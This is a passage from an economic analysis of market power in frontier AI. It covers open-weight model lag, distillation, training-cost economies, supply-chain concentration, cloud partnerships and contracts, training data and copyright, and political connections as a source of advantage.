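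Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten of these models from their sample because they had no data on the compute the models use while answering. With the ten included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

Epoch AI has compute estimates for some later models, including reasoning models, and labels how confident it is in each estimate. It also combines many benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

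| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Confidence in compute figure | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
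| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Even if GPT-5 used twice the estimated compute and Grok 4 used half, OpenAI still used less. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that the developer with the largest training run does not always have the best model. It also contradicts the regression's ranking of xAI slightly above OpenAI in efficiency.

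Better data would still not fully separate compute from know-how, because each helps to produce the other. Suppose a company discovers a better training method, wins customers with it, and uses the income and new investment to buy twice as many chips. A regression would attribute its next improvement to the chips, even though the method brought in the money for them. Compute also produces know-how, since researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers use most of their compute for experiments. A company with few chips can therefore test fewer ideas.

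### How far open-weight models trail

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models is a more direct measure of how long a lead lasts. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples.

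That rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 index points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Both estimates probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their most capable models, which then do not count towards the frontier.

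*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is a newer measurement that uses a different index. It found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag keeps growing until the next strong open model appears, so figures from release day make open developers look closer than they are on average.

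The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain why it finished behind Moonshot. Amazon may have devoted little of its capacity to Ergo, but the result fits the view that owning compute is not enough to reach the frontier.

The estimated lag is somewhat longer for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,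 which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, put the lag in general capability at four to eight months.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's own cyber index, on which Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was the top open model. The tests differ from AISI's, so the two results don't show whether the gap widened between July and October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

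The size of the lead varies by task, even within cybersecurity. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% at identifying software flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A lag of a few months can therefore hide a large difference in what a customer can do with the model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

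Anthropic itself has described a short lead. In September 2026, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to risks from a competitor's open model, but it has no obvious commercial reason to make its own lead sound short.

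The lag also seems to move in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides recent history into three eras and uses different tests for each. In each era, a closed developer moved ahead with a new kind of model, and open developers then worked out how to match it. They took more than a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the era of AI agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months, and GPT-5.2 for six.

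Three cycles are too few to establish the analysts' conclusion that the catch-up time halves with each era, and the result depends on which models and tests they selected. But in these cycles the gap jumped when a developer introduced a new method and then shrank as others learned it, which would be hard to explain if leads came only from larger training runs.

### How developers with less compute keep up

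To keep up, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute has to get more from it. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to train its own. Epoch AI examined how much each approach could help. Its main test was whether an approach helps companies with little compute more than those with a lot, since a tenfold gap stays the same if everyone adopts the same method.

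Smaller companies probably have no advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to use computing power more efficiently, and DeepSeek has published several efficient methods. But the leading companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also introduced many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

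Copying is often fast. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers released reasoning models within months, some of which used several times less compute. Knowing that an approach works saves a rival from exploring the alternatives, even if the inventor publishes few details. In biology, a small academic team took seven months or less to build a program similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The team finished before DeepMind had published its full method, although the copy was less accurate (80% against 90% on a standard measure).

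Hiring and copying spread methods to leaders as well as to smaller rivals, since leaders can hire from those rivals and read what they publish. A rival that learns a new method also needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Zhipu and MiniMax still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what they need.

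Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the approach that most clearly favours the follower. The follower gets some of the results of the leader's experiments and training without having to repeat them.

Distillation needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning ability into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

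DeepSeek's experiment also shows the limits of distillation. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The distilled models kept much more of R1's mathematics score than of its science score, so a gain on one test is weak evidence of general ability.

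The overall compute savings from distillation are uncertain. Epoch AI found much larger savings in mathematics than in science when comparing the distilled models with ordinary ones. It also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of that model's training. Epoch AI concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

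In a rough comparison from the table above, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress worth 7.5 times the compute, but it took from early 2023 to late 2024, which is too slow to explain the whole saving. The rest could come from distillation, Moonshot's own methods, or training aimed at the tests.

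Developers can also catch up by training an existing model further. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it for longer on more varied tasks, CNA reports. This let the company improve its model considerably without repeating the initial training. Distillation can't replace this kind of trial-and-error training, so a follower still needs the chips and software to run it.

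Two of these routes became harder in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag of Chinese models, previously three to six months, could grow to nine months.

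If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether chips or distillation mattered more, because the restrictions on both came at about the same time. Companies with their own chips but no access to the leaders' outputs would provide a better test. Raschka's December figures show no clear increase in the lag yet, but Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the restrictions took effect.

### How durable each advantage is

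A single new method seems to give its inventor a lead of five to nine months. A lead from know-how can last longer only if the developer keeps producing new methods faster than others copy the old ones. Some know-how may also be harder to copy than test scores suggest. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it.

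An advantage in compute can last for years, but at any one time it has produced a lead of only months in capability. The leader has to keep buying more chips to stay ahead, because a model that isn't improved soon loses its advantage. If rivals stay equally far behind in compute, their lag in capability may also stay roughly constant. Epoch AI thinks this happened between American and Chinese developers, whose gaps in compute and capability both changed little.

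A short lead that a company renews with every release can therefore be a lasting source of market power. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent era. If some customers always want the best model available, the leaders can charge them a premium each time, even though last year's best model is now cheap. The premium would shrink if rivals obtained similar amounts of compute, which depends on suppliers and export rules.

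Compute and know-how could also start to reinforce each other more strongly. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model to help with its research, including an unreleased model that rivals can't distil. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to grow within a few years. Compute would then produce know-how faster than rivals could copy it, and they could fall further behind even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

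## Who controls the chips, cloud capacity and data that developers need?

A few companies control the most specialised steps in making AI chips, and three companies sell most of the world's cloud capacity. Developers that rent this capacity pay part of their income to suppliers, several of which sell competing models. Data looks like a smaller obstacle, though newcomers may have to pay for text that earlier developers collected for free.

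### How training costs favour large developers

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) divides the cost of a model into three parts. Training the general model costs the developer a large amount once. Adapting it to a particular job, such as answering medical questions, adds a smaller one-off cost. Running the model then costs a little for every request.

The one-off costs do not grow with the number of customers, so a developer with more customers has a lower average cost. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has to recover $10 of training cost on each million, for an average cost of $11. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion has to recover only $1, for an average cost of $2. The larger developer can make a profit charging $3 per million tokens, while the smaller one would lose money at that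 price.

Besides these economies of scale, developers of general models benefit from economies of scope, because one model can write code, edit text and plan holidays. They can spread its training cost over all these uses, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one.

If smaller developers give up, the larger one can spend its profit on a better model and pull further ahead. The market may then tip, leaving one or a few firms with nearly all of it. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms lost money for years before a few survivors earned monopoly profits. Unlike people on a social network, however, ChatGPT users gain little directly from other users.

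How many developers survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. In a textbook model where n firms sell identical products in a market of size S, each firm has a fixed cost F and earns S/(n + 1)² before paying it. Five firms can cover their costs when S/F is 40. If the fixed cost then triples, four firms can cover it if the market doubles, and six can if the market quadruples.

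Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models tripled every year for 15 years. The amount spent is less certain than the trend. An earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million, three-quarters of it for compute. The later version puts the cost of the compute used to train Gemini Ultra at $130 million.

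### What has happened since 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of that year. In April 2024, Korinek and Vipra expected the market to form a top tier of a few well-funded developers with some market power, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a lower tier of many others competing hard.

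Seven months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

The market had still not tipped toward a single developer by 2026. Anthropic ranked sixth in Korinek and Vipra's April 2024 table, but two years later it had the largest share of business use through programming interfaces, at 32%. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts OpenAI's share at 25% and Google's at 20%.

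Anthropic's rise is consistent with the cost argument, because the company needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google to achieve it. Developers with less money fared worse. Inflection AI ranked fourth in the same table, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in this and similar deals.

Anthropic is also spreading its compute costs over more sales. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from* (2026), the company's spending on compute fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion,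 but fell from about 103% to 36% of revenue.

But Anthropic chose to increase this "fixed" cost fivefold. If developers raise their research budgets whenever their revenue grows, a larger developer may never spend much less per dollar of revenue than a smaller one. Figures for 2025 fit this view. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's reported revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic earned about a third as much and spent about $2.75 per dollar. The comparison is rough because the two companies serve different customers and were growing at different rates.

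### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each step between raw materials and finished models. The table uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML: 100% | about 10,000 |
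| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan: 92% | no figure |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms: about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI processors | One firm: 86% | no figure |
| Chip-design software | Top three: 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud capacity | Top three: 63% | 1,410 |
| Frontier models, by use on OpenRouter | Largest developer: 19% | about 1,150 |

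ASML, a Dutch company, sells chipmaking machines to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes and packages processors for the companies that design them, especially Nvidia. Cloud companies install the processors in data centres and rent them to developers. The data centres need electricity, and in the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

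Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among developers and severe among their suppliers. The claim about suppliers is better supported. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a small and atypical part of the market, and Besanson's shares of business use imply a concentration index of at least 2,049 (32² + 25² + 20²), which is above the threshold for high concentration. Even so, no developer has a position like that of ASML or TSMC.

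Control of a supply matters in two ways, depending on how much of the buyer's cost it makes up. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics:

percentage rise in unit cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in input's price

Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts, makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price hardly affects the chip's price. The danger is losing the supply altogether. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

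Higher compute prices and compute shortages can both hurt developers. Compute made up about 53% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, so a 10% increase in the price of compute would have raised those costs by about 5%. A developer that could not get enough compute at any price would have to limit customers' use of its models or delay its next one.

### Who profits when chips are scarce

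A shortage of chips keeps newcomers out, but existing developers do not necessarily profit from it. Suppose an hour on a chip costs its owner $2 and a developer can earn $10 with it. If chips are plentiful, competition between cloud companies pushes the rent down towards $2. If they are scarce, developers outbid one another until the rent approaches $10, and the owner keeps most of the $8 difference. A developer that signed a contract at $3 before the shortage still keeps $7 an hour.

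Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to one supplier, Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. We can't infer Microsoft's profit from this figure, because Microsoft had to pay for the chips, buildings and power.

Anthropic appears to have benefited from contracting for capacity early. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links this to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. After paying to serve its customers, it kept an estimated 85% of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 12% a year earlier.

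The 85% figure is much better evidence of a high markup than anything in Anthropic's 2025 accounts. It falls to 66% after partner fees and marketing. It is also an average, so serving one more customer could cost more or less than the average. The figure may fall in future. Anthropic says demand exceeded its capacity and the short-term compute it buys in such periods usually costs more. New hardware will also arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

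### Owning capacity or renting it

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own cloud, where it also trains Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft also own clouds and design chips. SpaceX, which now owns the maker of the Grok models, has large data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly rented their computing capacity.

A developer that owns its cloud avoids a supplier's markup and can put its own models first when capacity runs short. But it gives up rental income on the chips it uses itself, as Google does with the chips it uses for Gemini, and it bears the loss if chips sit idle. It also still depends on TSMC and ASML.

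SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows that an owner of chips may prefer renting them to a rival over withholding them. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share listing documents, which describe a May 2026 deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, including the one where SpaceX was training Grok 5. The companies later enlarged the deal, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. That is twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of early 2026.

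Anthropic could lose this capacity quickly. Once initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Most of its other large contracts run much longer, as the list in Tom's Hardware shows:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
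| Google and others (TPUs) | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale (Nvidia chips) | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases |
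| Lambda (Nvidia chips) | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

The total is about $782–807 billion, including fixed minimums, upper limits and estimates. The five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

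These contracts protect Anthropic against a shortage, and they may make it harder for a newcomer to get chips in the next few years. They also tie Anthropic to a competitor, because more than half of the total is for TPUs, which Google designs. Using several suppliers reduces the risk that any one of them could cut Anthropic off, but moving work between different kinds of chip takes time and engineering effort.

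### Cloud companies as investors, resellers and rivals

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports, the investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what each side received, although not every term applied to every partnership.

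The developers got money, discounted compute and access to the cloud companies' customers. In return, the cloud companies got shares or a claim on profits, part of the developers' revenue, and some exclusive rights. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. This "circular spending", as the report calls it, reduces how much the investor stands to lose.

FTC staff listed three risks to watch: a cloud company might limit other developers' access to compute, a developer might find it hard to switch cloud providers, and a cloud company could use confidential information about its partner's models and customers to build competing products. The staff report does not conclude that any company broke the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson and a second commissioner supported the report only in part.

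Anthropic also depends on cloud providers for sales. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through the clouds of Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Amazon and Google can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms. Anthropic warns investors that conflicts of interest could affect its access to compute, but also presents the partnerships as a fast way to reach customers.

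### When it pays to weaken a rival's access

Vertical foreclosure happens when a company that supplies its competitors uses that position to weaken them. A cloud company could do this by delaying a rival developer's access to chips. A developer could do it to competitors that build products on its model. For example, Anthropic sells Claude to the makers of programming tools such as Cursor, which compete with its own Claude Code.

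Besanson's model covers the second kind of case. A developer can give its own product faster responses, longer inputs or extra features. An assistant that chooses tools for its user can favour the developer's own. The developer can also reserve its most capable model for itself and selected partners.

A developer that supplies its model to a rival can win customers by degrading the rival's service, but it risks losing the income from that rival. Suppose a start-up has 1,000 customers and the developer earns $5 a month from each by supplying the model. The developer slows the service, 200 customers leave, and 100 of them switch to the developer's own product, which earns it $20 a month from each. The developer gains $2,000 a month and loses $1,000. But if the start-up switches to another model and keeps its customers, the developer gains nothing and loses $5,000 a month. In this example, degrading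 the service is profitable on average only if the chance that the start-up switches is below one in six.

Besanson derives a general condition for the developer's own product to get better service than its rivals' products:

α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side represents the gains from winning customers, which depend on how much the model matters to the product's quality (α), the profit margin on the developer's own product (m), its market share (s₀) and each rival's share (s). The right side represents the lost income from selling access, which depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival buys it (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to quality (η) and the quality that rivals receive (q).

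Discrimination is therefore more likely when the developer's own product is very profitable, and less likely when access is expensive or rivals can easily leave. Part of the left side comes from improving the developer's own product, so a gap in quality does not prove that the developer made anyone else's service worse.

The paper also scores individual companies, but those scores do not follow from the formula. It gives Google a quality gap of 0.27, yet with its own values for Google (α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and 20 rivals), the left side of the formula can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share, even before subtracting lost income. The ranking of Google and OpenAI as most likely to discriminate is best read as Besanson's judgement. The model also assumes a single supplier, while many customers can choose among several.

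The same reasoning suggests that cloud companies have mixed incentives towards Anthropic. Google would gain if Gemini won Claude's customers, but that would also put a contract worth at least $114.5 billion at risk and reduce the value of Google's Anthropic shares. Google would have less reason to want Anthropic to do well if it sold those shares or could easily rent the contracted capacity to someone else.

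A regulator could look for discrimination by sending identical requests through a developer's own product and its public interface at the same time. Besanson proposes repeating this for months and comparing response times, errors, usage limits and available features. The comparison would have to allow for differences in price, region and volume. Even then, the developer's own product may be faster for legitimate reasons, such as storing common answers.

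One case from early 2026 shows how hard it is to establish intent. Software developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving compute to its next models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in users' requests could have produced the same pattern. He found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over its customers' tools.

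Safety can also be a reason to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities, and kept it from most paying customers. This could give the partners a commercial advantage, but releasing the model widely could have helped attackers. Besanson suggests checking whether the developer publishes its reasons, admits competitors with a similar need, and sets conditions for wider release. Anthropic did all three, and its partners included Google and Microsoft.

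### Text from the web, archives and platforms

Developers train general models on text they collect from websites, license from publishers or take from their own services. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) argues that control of data and compute creates steep barriers to entry. It also cites opponents who think newcomers can buy data, use open collections or generate training text with a model (synthetic data).

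Some sources of training data have become harder to use. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A developer that copied those sites earlier may still have the text. Google, Meta and xAI also have data from YouTube, Facebook and X that competitors cannot freely collect.

Exclusive data has not guaranteed success. Meta owns some of the world's largest social networks, yet it got much less from its compute than OpenAI or Anthropic did. DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier without a comparable platform. Synthetic data helps such companies, but producing it takes compute, so it partly replaces the data barrier with a compute barrier. Models can also get worse if developers train them carelessly on other models' output.

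Copyright law affects which of these sources a newcomer can afford. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use and so did not require the authors' permission, but that fair use did not cover Anthropic's collection of pirated copies. That September, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

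The ruling may have lowered costs for a newcomer that buys its books. If buying and scanning a copy costs $20, the same number of books would cost $10 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The settlement made piracy far riskier, especially for small companies. Anthropic could absorb a payment equal to about a third of its 2025 revenue, but a start-up with little revenue could not pay the same amount.

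The law remained unsettled after these events. Another federal judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, but mainly because the writers who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, and he suggested that better evidence could change the result. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a third judge had already rejected a fair-use defence by a company that used legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic still lists copyright disputes among its risks.

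If courts eventually require licences for most training data, large developers will probably gain an advantage over newcomers, because a licence fee is another fixed cost. A publisher's fee of $50 million a year would add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $50 billion a year, and 10% to those of one that spends $500 million.

### Do more users lead to better models?

Users' ratings, corrections and abandoned tasks give a developer data that it cannot buy. If this data improves the model and so attracts more users, the leading developer could improve its model faster than its rivals.

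Whether a developer with more data pulls further ahead depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. Suppose that every doubling of a developer's records improves its model by the same amount. If a leader with 100 million records and a follower with 10 million both double their totals in a year, their models improve equally, so the leader stays ahead but does not pull away. If the value of new records falls faster than this, the follower catches up. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans that reaches this last result, and they add that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models.

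OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but Anthropic, with a much smaller consumer product, led in business use. Feedback from casual conversations may therefore do little to improve models for professional work.

Traces could be more valuable. These are records of each step an AI agent took, such as the files it opened and the changes it made. In programming, an AI developer can often tell which traces to learn from by checking whether the finished code passed its tests. Besanson reports that Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools, which gives Anthropic many opportunities to collect traces.

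Anthropic's strength in programming fits the theory that user data improves models, but Anthropic could equally have built a better model first and attracted programmers with it. Its access to their data is also limited, because its standard commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training on business customers' content. Reuters reports that usage-based customers provided $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion revenue that year. Developers can produce traces without customers by running agents on practice tasks, but this also requires compute. Measuring the value of user data directly would require a developer to train the same model with and without it and publish the difference.

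## Can access to officials protect a developer's position?

In other industries, politically connected firms tend to grow faster and survive longer than their competitors. No comparable evidence shows that access to officials has given a frontier developer lasting market power. In the best-documented AI case, Anthropic lost official favour. The Pentagon excluded its models in March 2026, and in November the company completed the largest share offering on record.

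### How access could become market power

Access protects a developer only if officials give it something that competitors cannot get as easily. If every large developer can meet the same officials, none gains an advantage over the others, though all may gain one over a newcomer.

Government contracts bring in revenue and can also persuade other customers to buy. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government a "public validator" of new technology. A contract adds to market power if officials award it for reasons other than price and quality, or if replacing the model later costs so much that the agency ignores better offers.

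Officials can also keep a competitor out of government work. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Any American developer that sells to the government may gain from these restrictions, whether or not it lobbied for them.

Permits determine whether a developer can sell its models or build data centres. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic took its models offline while the company negotiated, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Delays in building permits and grid connections can leave chips idle. If two developers buy the same chips and one gets electricity a year earlier, the other loses a year of income while its hardware ages.

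The five American developers with early testing agreements may learn what officials worry about before a newcomer does, and may get answers sooner. The leaders release new models about every 51 days, so a developer that waited 30 days longer than a rival for clearance would lose more than half of that interval. But an agreement does not guarantee a fast release, since Axios reports that OpenAI also faced government delays in releasing its latest model.

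Standards set out how developers should test a model or document its risks. If a standard requires a test that one developer already runs, that developer has to change almost nothing, while a rival with an equally good test has to build a second one. Developers' staff often know the most about such tests, so their advice can both help officials and favour their employer.

Officials may also depend on developers for technical information. A developer that is the main source of facts about its own models can influence which dangers officials notice and which remedies they consider practical.

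### Political connections in other industries

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Italy. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records of Italian firms, workers, patents and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one local politician. These politicians matter to firms because local governments issue many permits and licences.

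In the 2020 revision of the working paper, an average of 4.5% of the firms in an industry were connected, but they accounted for a third of employment. Market leaders employed the most politicians and applied for the fewest patents per 100 office workers, a pattern that Akcigit and colleagues call the "leadership paradox".

The study's economic model suggests why large firms seek connections. Regulation imposes a cost on every firm, and a connected firm can avoid part of it. If a connection costs €1 million a year and saves a firm 5% of its sales, it saves more than it costs only for firms with annual sales above €20 million. A small newcomer then has to offer a better product than the established firm while bearing a cost that the established firm avoids.

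The Italian data are consistent with this account. In markets where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the entry rate of new firms was 0.3 points lower. Firms that employed a high-ranking politician were about 24% less likely to close in a given year than unconnected firms of similar size and market share. These comparisons do not show what caused the differences. Successful firms may find it easier to recruit politicians, and other features of a market could both discourage newcomers and lead established firms to seek connections.

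Akcigit and colleagues therefore examined close elections. Suppose two similar firms each employ a politician, but from rival parties, and one party wins by a handful of votes. Luck then largely determines which firm is connected to the majority. Over the following year, employment grew 3.9 percentage points more at firms on the winning side (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 7.4 points).

Productivity growth did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the confidence interval runs from about −7 to +5 points, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible. The employment result compares firms connected to winners with firms connected to losers, so some of the gap may come from setbacks at the firms connected to losers.

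Public contracts appear to be one source of these gains. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026), in *The Economic Returns of Firms’ Political Connections*, studied close mayoral elections in Brazil and found that connected firms won more public contracts and higher-value ones. Bocconi University's *Political Connections Increase a Firm's Revenues by 5.7%* describes a study of Italian manufacturers in which the revenue gain was largest in areas with high public spending and corruption.

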